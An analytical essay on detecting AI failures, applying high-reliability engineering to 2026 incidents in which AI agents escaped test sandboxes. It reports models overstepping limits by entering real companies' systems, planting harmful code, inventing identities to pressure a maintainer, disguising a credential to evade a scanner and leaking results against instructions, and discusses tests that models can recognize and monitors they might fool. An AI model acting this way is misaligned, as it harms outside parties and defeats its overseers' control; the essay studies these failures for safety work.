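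An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, saw that the task had become impossible, and used a command to end the run. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times, then looked for other machines. None of its eight attempts to stop alerted anyone, whereas a sailor's call to halt flying on an aircraft carrier gets a response.

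A working way to quit the task might have prevented at least one of the other incidents. Researchers replayed the internal research model's run with an added instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty. In every replay, the model ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

### The British test, Meta and Google

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident between 25 and 28 July. Its testers had deliberately given the models internet access. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's finding that the models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, with no known harm. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* also quotes figures showing that the actions came from 10 of the attempts and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. Dunton's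 (2026) *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept it.

The institute caught this within about three days. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that ordinary security monitoring detected a test machine connecting through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended the tests and isolated the machines. The monitoring could catch the problem without recognizing a misbehaving AI, because the machine had no obvious reason to connect through Tor.

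This behaviour occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, so it was not rare under the right conditions. At that rate, 40 runs of a similar challenge would have had a 97% chance of revealing it at least once. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal it because, as the company admits, it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Running the existing tests many more times might not have helped.

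Anthropic later built a simulated hacking exercise that reproduced behaviour from its own incidents and from the institute's. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting harmful code or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and only when they had correctly said that the environment was simulated. The exercise is therefore uncertain evidence of what they would do on the real internet. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so all three rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary test.

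CNN reported in August that Meta had also confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported the same of Google in September. By then, five organizations with different models and test environments had experienced the same general kind of failure, so it is hard to blame on one careless contractor.

### Repairs and outside review

OpenAI shut down ExploitGym, removed the compromised server from its research environment and initially cut off all outgoing connections from the test machines. It stopped using the research model on 25 July. It has promised to run regular automated attacks on its own defences, monitor models' written reasoning and handle incidents more centrally.

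Anthropic built a live monitor that blocks an action if a model seems to be trying to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The monitor then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, which is to be expected because it was designed after them. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now monitor runs live and check before each test that the sandbox is closed.

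Two of the new rules would help however the sandbox failed. Testers should tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures a machine, the first statement still applies, but the second becomes false and the model may treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model entered real systems after failing to reach or defeat its intended target, and the trouble at OpenAI began with tasks that agents could not complete. Testers can easily detect when a target has gone offline, and could end the run automatically.

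METR has examined the OpenAI incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. In September, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews in which employees may share confidential information. Such a review can help even before it begins, since Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it was preparing records for someone else to read.

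### Months of failure or a fast lesson

One way to judge these events is by how long the failures lasted and what brought them to an end.

| Incident | Who noticed first | When the tester found out | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 20 July, a week after the last action | Hugging Face stopped it |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | August, about seven months later | The run used up its computing allowance |
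| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 24 July | The victim's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | PyPI, but only the package | 24 July | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The model | 24 July | The model stopped |
| UK institute's test | The institute | 28 July, within about three days | The institute ended the tests |

No one at Anthropic or its contractor stopped any of the company's four incidents. On this evidence, live detection failed badly, and the most capable developers did worse at it than Hugging Face and a government institute with ordinary security monitoring.

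The record after 21 July is much better. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, found three incidents a day later and published them within another week. It called the incidents "valuable warning shots" and urged other developers to search their own logs. By September, Meta and Google had confirmed incidents too. Airlines learned from crashes in much the same way, but AI developers learned from break-ins that, as far as anyone knows, did no serious harm.

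However, the lesson did not spread quickly enough to prevent the next incident. The UK institute's test began four days after OpenAI's announcement and one day after Anthropic had found what Mythos 5 did on PyPI. A warning on 24 July to everyone testing that model might have prevented most of the trouble. Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was also too favourable. Relying largely on what the models had written about their beliefs, the company described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. Six weeks later, after the replays, it withdrew that judgment and called the behaviour misaligned.

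The fast learning also depended on transcripts that accurately showed what the models had done. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to conceal their actions in these four incidents, and staff could reconstruct a January break-in by reading its transcript in August. The company expects that more capable models may be able to evade its monitors. If a model hid its actions, a search of old transcripts could miss the break-in.

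## When detection can replace foresight, and whether AI qualifies

People caught some of the failures described so far within a minute and missed others for months. Comparing the main cases shows that foresight alone doesn't explain the difference.

| Case | Did anyone foresee it? | Who noticed? | How long did it take? | What contained it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arresting-gear setting | The danger, but not each cause | Sailors listening on the radio | Seconds | A correction or an aborted landing |
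| Failed cable on the *Truman* | Yes | Nobody | At least fifty landings passed | Nothing, though the crew ejected |
| Three Mile Island | The loss of the pumps, but not the combination | Operators, who misread the relief valve | 8 minutes for the closed valves, over two hours for the relief valve | The containment building |
| Cerro Grande fire | Yes | The burn boss | Hours | A thousand firefighters, after twelve days |
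| False klaxon, October 1962 | No | An officer who telephoned to check, in Sagan's account | Minutes | A recall before take-off |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Yes | Officers who checked the sensors | About a minute | The same check |
| *Columbia* | Yes, but NASA came to accept it | Photo analysts | A day | Nothing |
| Aloha Flight 243 | The cracks, but not that they would join | A passenger, who told nobody | Unknown | A quick landing, and luck |
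| Wrong dose in a hospital | Yes | A nurse who knows the right dose | Varies widely | The nurse, or nothing |
| ChatGPT's flattery | Yes, but not this cause | Some testers, then users | Days | A rollback |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | The general danger only | Hugging Face | About two and a half days | Hugging Face |
| Early Opus 4.6 in a real system | The general danger only | Anthropic | About seven months | A limit on computing |

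In nearly every row of the table, someone had foreseen at least the kind of harm that occurred. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is typical. According to the paper, the hazards behind disasters such as Bhopal and *Challenger*, which people think of as freak accidents, were well known, and organizations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. If so, many cases that appear to test detection actually test whether people act on what they know. The false klaxon is the table's clearest case of detection without foresight.

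Detection made up for missing foresight when five conditions all held. The failure produced a visible sign, and someone who could recognize it was looking. That person had the authority to act, a response existed, and enough time remained before the harm became irreversible.

Detection often failed because one condition was missing, even when others were met. The transcript of the early Opus 4.6 run contained many warning signs, but nobody read it. The passenger on Flight 243 saw the crack but could not judge what it meant. NASA's engineers recognized a possible danger to *Columbia* but had no authority to order pictures of the wing, and the manager who had that authority believed nothing could be done. An organization can therefore spend heavily on sensors and gain nothing if nobody has the power to stop the operation.

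### The race against irreversible harm

A simple formula describes the condition about time. Suppose that the time people take to notice a failure follows an exponential distribution with mean *D*. This means that they are equally likely to notice it in any given hour, however long they have already missed it. Once they notice, they need a time *R* to stop it, and the harm becomes irreversible after a time *H*. They catch the failure if they notice it within *H* − *R*, and the chance of that is

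*P* = 1 − exp(−(*H* − *R*)/*D*)

or zero if *H* is no greater than *R*. The table gives the results when the response takes two hours.

| Average time to notice | Harm irreversible after 3 hours | After 1 day | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 day | 4% | 60% | Almost 100% |
| 1 week | 0.6% | 12% | 99% |
| 90 days | 0.05% | 1% | 28% |

An average of 90 days is plausible. One of Anthropic's models entered a real company's system in April 2026, and the company found out in late July.

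To catch 95% of failures, people must on average notice them in about a third of the time available, because the chance of missing one is then exp(−3), or about 5%. If harm becomes irreversible after a day and the response takes two hours, people have 22 hours to notice the failure, so *D* can be at most 7.3 hours.

The formula also shows when a faster response is worthwhile. If *H* and *D* are both one day, cutting the response from two hours to one raises the chance of success only from 60% to 62%. If *H* is three hours and *D* is one hour, the same cut raises it from 63% to 86%. An organization facing slow harm therefore gains most by noticing sooner, while one facing fast harm also needs a response prepared in advance.

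The model leaves out much, and most of the omissions make it too optimistic. For example, it treats *H* as known and fixed. Suppose instead that harm becomes irreversible after 2 hours in half of all failures and after 46 hours in the other half. The average is still 24 hours, but with *D* at one day the chance of success falls from 60% to 42%, because nobody can stop the 2-hour failures in time.

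The chance of noticing also changes over time. A fire becomes easier to see as it grows, whereas NASA's managers found foam loss less alarming each time it did no harm. Some failures never produce a readable sign. If a quarter of failures are like this, no improvement in *D* will raise the chance of success above 75%. People who notice a sign may not act on it, as when OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test continue in June 2026. The formula also leaves out harm that occurs before the point of no return.

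Finally, *P* is the chance of catching one failure. If an organization has ten failures and a 60% chance of catching each, it will catch all ten about 0.6% of the time. With a 99% chance of catching each, it will catch all ten about 90% of the time. Detection therefore works best when good design has already made failures rare.

### From Dietterich to Byrnes

Researchers were applying high-reliability theory to AI well before the incidents of 2025 and 2026. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argued that in high-risk uses, an AI system and the people around it must together function as a high-reliability organization. Dietterich wanted the AI to watch for anomalies in its own behaviour, the human team and the surroundings. It should also look for complacency or overconfidence in the team, and have the power to halt operations when it finds them.

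Dietterich added that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organization can't become reliable. Police in South Wales had tried face recognition at 15 public events, where it correctly identified 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were wrong. Officers could handle that many false alarms if they had time to check each match, but not if the same software were in a body camera and the person in front of them might be armed. In terms of the five conditions, an officer with the body camera has a sign and the authority to act but no time to find out whether the sign is true.

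*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) also recommended high-reliability practices, but argued that AI developers would have to go beyond them because AI accidents pose novel risks. Both works were written when few AI systems acted for hours without supervision. Dietterich mostly pictured AI as a team member that helps people notice trouble. In 2026 the AI was often the source of the trouble, and its developers had to decide how far to trust a similar AI to report it.

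The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises a more fundamental objection. He used to work at an engineering firm alongside people who built devices that had to work the first time, and *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how they did it. They knew exactly what the device should do and in what conditions. They compared detailed models of its performance with extensive test data, so that a mismatch would expose something they had overlooked. One group built a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test it against heat, radiation and vacuum on the ground, but not inside the sun's atmosphere, so they relied on their understanding to infer from the tests how it would perform there.

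Byrnes applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself for years. Nobody could write a specification for such a system, because it would do things that nobody has yet thought of. Developers could test it safely only in settings very unlike the world it would eventually act in. Such systems would have to behave well the first time they had a real opportunity to seize power irreversibly, because developers would get no second attempt. Byrnes concludes that only deep understanding could justify confidence in advance, and says he doesn't know how to get it.

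In the timing model's terms, Byrnes describes a case in which *H* is shorter than *R*. Even immediate detection is then useless, which leaves only foresight.

### Objections to Byrnes

Byrnes rejects the objection that developers need to specify only what an AI must not do, such as break the law. In his view, a capable AI will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions that it follows to the letter. If developers want it to follow the spirit of the list, a long list is no easier to instil than the single rule "Don't do bad things."

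A reader who commented on the essay took the objection further, citing Nancy Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents. Engineers can name the outcomes they want to avoid, work out which system states make them possible, and keep the system out of those states. This objection is better because it relies less on the AI's motives. A developer can withhold a password or leave a machine unconnected without knowing what the AI wants. But this works only if the limits hold, and OpenAI's agents found flaws in theirs more than once.

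Another objection is that AI improves gradually, so developers can learn from small failures as they go. Byrnes compares this to checking whether a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere by first testing one with a tenth of the yield. A safe result would provide little evidence about the full-sized bomb. The comparison is a fair warning against taking comfort from small successes, but it is less convincing about small failures, which can reveal a problem before it becomes catastrophic. The 2026 break-ins gave developers good reason to close their test environments and monitor them more carefully, though such repairs cannot prove that a much more capable model will be safe.

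Some readers thought engineers could at least make AI very reliable at narrow tasks, for example by making one step of a language model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes answers that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. He adds that nobody has yet made a language model that users can't trick into breaking its rules.

A commenter with experience of large computer systems suggested redundancy. If 99.9% of an AI's copies behave well, people could combine them into a reliable system, much as they build reliable institutions from unreliable people. This works only if the copies fail independently. Suppose three copies vote and each is wrong once in 1,000 decisions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. If one error in ten affects all three copies at once, the majority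 is wrong about 102 times in a million, or 34 times as often. Copies of one model share the same training, so the proportion of shared errors may well be higher than one in ten.

Kroll and colleagues would object to this approach because they reject the idea that AI is too new for traditional safety methods, and they think worrying about hypothetical future AI distracts from the harm existing systems cause. They prefer to examine the organization around a model, including its incentives and how it handles bad news. The 2026 incidents support this emphasis, since misunderstandings between companies and slow responses contributed to several of them. But it doesn't address Byrnes's argument, because a healthy organization may still lack the understanding to predict how a new system will behave in conditions the organization can't test.

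Byrnes makes a strong case about failures that are irreversible from the start, but he doesn't show that most AI failures are of this kind, and the ones developers have reported so far were not.

### Normalization of deviance at AI developers

The *Columbia* accident showed that people can detect a danger repeatedly and come to accept it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton et al., 2026) argues that the same conditions exist at AI developers. It identifies four mechanisms in the histories of *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and finds each of them in AI.

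Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who urge caution have to prove their case. Each release without a catastrophe seems to justify the next. Safety teams may discover problems, but their findings may not reach or influence the people who decide on a release. Developers write, run and enforce most of the tests meant to restrain them, much as Boeing's employees did much of the certification work for the regulator. The danger at NASA and Boeing grew inside mature procedures, whereas AI developers have no settled standard against which to notice that they are drifting.

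Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the well-documented disasters they chose show how normalization works but not how often it leads to disaster. They also concede that "consistency is not proof", since departing safety researchers and revised safety policies could equally be signs of an organization that is learning. They suggest that a learning company's policies should change after new information about safety, while those of a company that is normalizing danger should loosen after moves by competitors.

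The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after taking a compromised server offline, which looks like normalization, but Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began to review them.

The paper's most useful recommendation is to require positive evidence of safety before each stage of a model's release. Developers often release models in stages, but the stages offer little protection if each one goes ahead unless someone proves that the last one failed. Barkett and colleagues would also give the power to halt a release to people who don't answer to those in charge of it.

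### Signs that a model may hide

The best case for early detection in AI comes from *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes OpenAI's internal use of a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. OpenAI first gave access to a limited number of staff and monitored the model, which behaved badly in ways that the tests before release had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. The company then replayed some of the incidents with the new monitor running.

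The monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. But the set of replays was small, and a replay doesn't always repeat the original behaviour. One of the actions OpenAI rated low-severity was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out. OpenAI published this account the day before it announced the break-in at Hugging Face, so monitoring one use well evidently did not protect all the others.

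An AI developer can often run a model again from the moment before its mistake and change one thing at a time. Few organizations can study their failures this way. NASA, for example, could not fly *Columbia*'s last mission again with a better camera.

AI systems can also leave a nearly complete written record, which another model can read cheaply. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes both the value and the limits of such records. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters on contractors' conversations and the logging that would have sent suspicious ones for review, so the safeguard and the means of noticing its absence failed together. But the raw transcripts survived, and Anthropic had a model read every message a person had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, about one in 111,000. Of these, 757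 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from authorized attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the authorized attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Unlike the fault in this case, an AI model might try to hide its failures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer who now works there, borrows a distinction from industrial maintenance. A flat tyre on a moving car is an evident failure, because the driver soon notices it. A flat spare tyre is a hidden failure, which the driver may discover only when it is needed. The engineer warns that AI developers can turn evident failures into hidden ones. If they train a model until it stops failing a test for deception, they may have taught it to be honest or to deceive without failing the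 test.

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, which weakens the evidence from testing. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its rate of bad behaviour, with 95% confidence. But if it recognizes 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 are informative, and the bound rises to 3%. If it recognizes all of them, the tests provide no bound on its rate of bad behaviour elsewhere.

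None of the organizations in the earlier cases had to monitor a technology that could hide its own failures. Foam fell the same way whether or not a camera was recording it, and when accidents in Sagan's cases were hidden, officers hid them. If an AI model conceals its failures, noticing them may take longer as the model becomes more capable, even if the developer's monitoring stays as good as before.

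### Who watches, and what they can undo

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026) reports that developers now oversee the agents they use internally mainly with AI monitors built from their own models. This is hard to avoid, because people can't read everything that thousands of agents write, but a monitor may share the blind spots of the model it monitors. In Anthropic's experiments, a fresh copy of a model recognized evidence that the original had explained away, which offers some hope. But a fresh copy can correct only errors that arose during the task. It is unlikely to correct a mistaken belief that both copies learned in training, the AI equivalent of an error in the flight deck's table of settings. Combining diverse models, as Dietterich advises, seems more useful here than adding copies of the same one.

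A monitor can also look in the wrong place. In one of OpenAI's incidents, an automated scanner blocked a long-running model from using a credential to retrieve other systems' private answers. The model then disguised the credential so the scanner would not recognize it. Each step could look acceptable on its own. But the model described what it was doing, both to the user and in its written reasoning, so a monitor that read either would have had clear evidence of the problem. Detecting such cases depends on models continuing to reason in words that people can understand and that reflect what the models are doing.

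The authority to halt should be the easiest condition for AI developers to meet. Stopping a test usually wastes some computing time but does no other harm, so a junior employee could have the power to do it, just as a sailor on a flight deck can stop a landing. A monitor can have this power too. OpenAI's new monitor pauses a session and alerts the user, who can investigate and let the model continue if the alarm was false. This gives the final decision to someone who wants the work finished, which may be a weakness. Halting will also become less safe if people come to depend on AI for services that can't stop suddenly, as aborting a landing is less safe at a busy airport than at sea.

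A developer can withdraw a model much more easily than its effects. In another incident, the long-running model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted its results on the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly took the entry down, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited the method. Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model, produced one of them. The leak was harmless and may even have helped the contest, but OpenAI could not have recalled a stolen password or dangerous software either.

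Many responses also need several organizations to act together. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies concentrate on preventing failures and contain little about what happens when prevention fails. It proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would record in advance what they would do in given scenarios, what would trigger those actions and what resources they would commit. Drills and real incidents would keep the scenarios up to date. With such a plan, the British testers might have received a warning about Mythos 5 before their own incident. The registry would be less useful for a failure that fits none of its scenarios, unless the plans start from outcomes, such as a model that has escaped onto outside computers, without specifying the cause.

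### Speed and numbers

Running many copies of a model shortens the time before harm becomes irreversible, but it also gives people more chances to notice a fault. Suppose one copy with a certain fault would take 1,000 hours to do irreversible harm (*H*), people would notice the fault after 100 hours on average (*D*), and they would need two hours to respond (*R*). If *n* copies share the fault, and harm and signs of the fault both accumulate *n* times as fast, *H* and *D* are each divided by *n*, while *R* stays the same.

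| Copies | Time to irreversible harm | Average time to notice | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 100 hours | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 10 hours | 1 hour | Over 99.9% |
| 400 | 2.5 hours | 15 minutes | 86% |
| 500 | 2 hours | 12 minutes | 0% |

The number of copies makes little difference to the developer up to 100, but at 500 the developer has no chance of stopping them in time. Past a certain scale, the response is too slow for better monitoring to make up for it. People who need two hours to meet and decide would have to let an automatic system stop the copies in seconds, and accept that it will sometimes stop them needlessly.

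AI therefore meets the five conditions reasonably well when a developer gives a model to a few people, limits what it can reach, reads its records promptly and can stop it at once. It meets them poorly when many copies act on the open internet, and it may not meet them at all if the model can recognize its monitors and deceive them. A developer can move a system from the first situation to the second by giving the same model more access.

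### What a safety case can claim from monitoring

A safety case for an advanced AI system will almost certainly rest on an incomplete list of hazards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of such systems, and count identifying those risks among the open problems. Monitoring can't show that the list is complete, but it can support the narrower claim that the developer will probably notice and stop a failure in a particular use, whether or not it is on the list, before the harm exceeds a stated limit. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that developers may have to show that they can detect and manage sudden risks and that they have emergency plans.

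The developer would first have to measure how often its monitors detect faults, by planting some and counting how many they catch. If the monitors catch all of 300 planted faults, the rule of three puts their miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, but only for faults like the planted ones. To estimate how well the monitors would detect the kinds of fault that nobody planned for, which are the main concern, testers could invent new kinds and keep them secret from the people who build the monitors.

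If monitors tend to catch or miss all faults of the same kind together, the number of kinds tested matters more than the number of examples. Suppose testers invent 300 faults, 30 of each of ten kinds, and the monitors catch them all. The 95% upper bound on the share of kinds that the monitors would miss is still 26%, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. To bring it below 5%, the testers would need about 59 kinds, all of them caught. Even this assumes that the invented kinds are a fair sample of what could happen, and the testers may all overlook the same kind of failure.

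Planted faults also help to interpret a clean record. Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it in internal use, and that the developer would detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If there is a 10% chance that a model has attempted subversion and the monitors would catch half of all attempts, a clean record lowers the chance only to about 5%. If they would catch 95%, it lowers the chance to about 0.6%.

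The second kind of evidence is about response. Jotautaitė's proposals for testing monitors deliberately leave out sandboxes and other means of containment, so a developer that passed every test would have shown only that it can notice a problem. It would still need drills in which an alarm arrives without warning, including at weekends, when Hugging Face seems to have lost time. The safety case should report slow response times as well as the average, because slow responses are the most likely to come too late. Drills should also test whether staff stop a run when the evidence is ambiguous, which is harder than recognizing an obvious attack.

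Finally, the developer has to limit the harm a model can do before anyone stops it. This is straightforward for some kinds of harm, such as overspending. Suppose a faulty model spends up to its limit of $100 an hour, and people take ten hours on average to notice and two more to respond. The average loss is then $1,200. In one case in twenty, they will take more than 30 hours to notice and lose over $3,200. The limit works even if nobody knows why the model is overspending. No similar measure exists for persuasion or dangerous knowledge, so the developer would have to limit whom the model can talk to and what it can publish, which also makes it less useful.

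A company that measures its detection rate can also estimate how many failures it misses. If its monitors catch 80% of serious failures and caught 12 last year, there were probably about 15 in all, three of which went unnoticed. The estimate is too low if some kinds of failure escape every monitor. Still, a safety case that includes this estimate would be more informative than one that includes only the 12 detected failures.

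### Evaluators inside the companies

Readers of a safety case also need a reason to believe the measurements. Until recently, outside evaluators usually saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing that late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also had limited freedom to publish. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report (METR, 2026).

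In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

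The first results showed how much that exception can cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal and did, so readers know they are relying on METR's judgment, but they can't check it.

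The access led to a disagreement that outsiders could not have had with Anthropic on equal terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning threshold is useful only if people agree on when it has been crossed, and the company that would have to act has a reason to recognize the crossing late.

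OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Examining those failures comes close to directly measuring what detection overlooks.

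The terms grant less access than an employee has. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

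SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

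The criticism is right that embedded evaluators lack authority. They can recognize a warning sign, and they have less reason than the developer to explain it away, but they can't stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Barkett and colleagues would go further and have evaluators who don't depend on the companies they examine for access or money, just as American air accident investigators don't depend on airlines.
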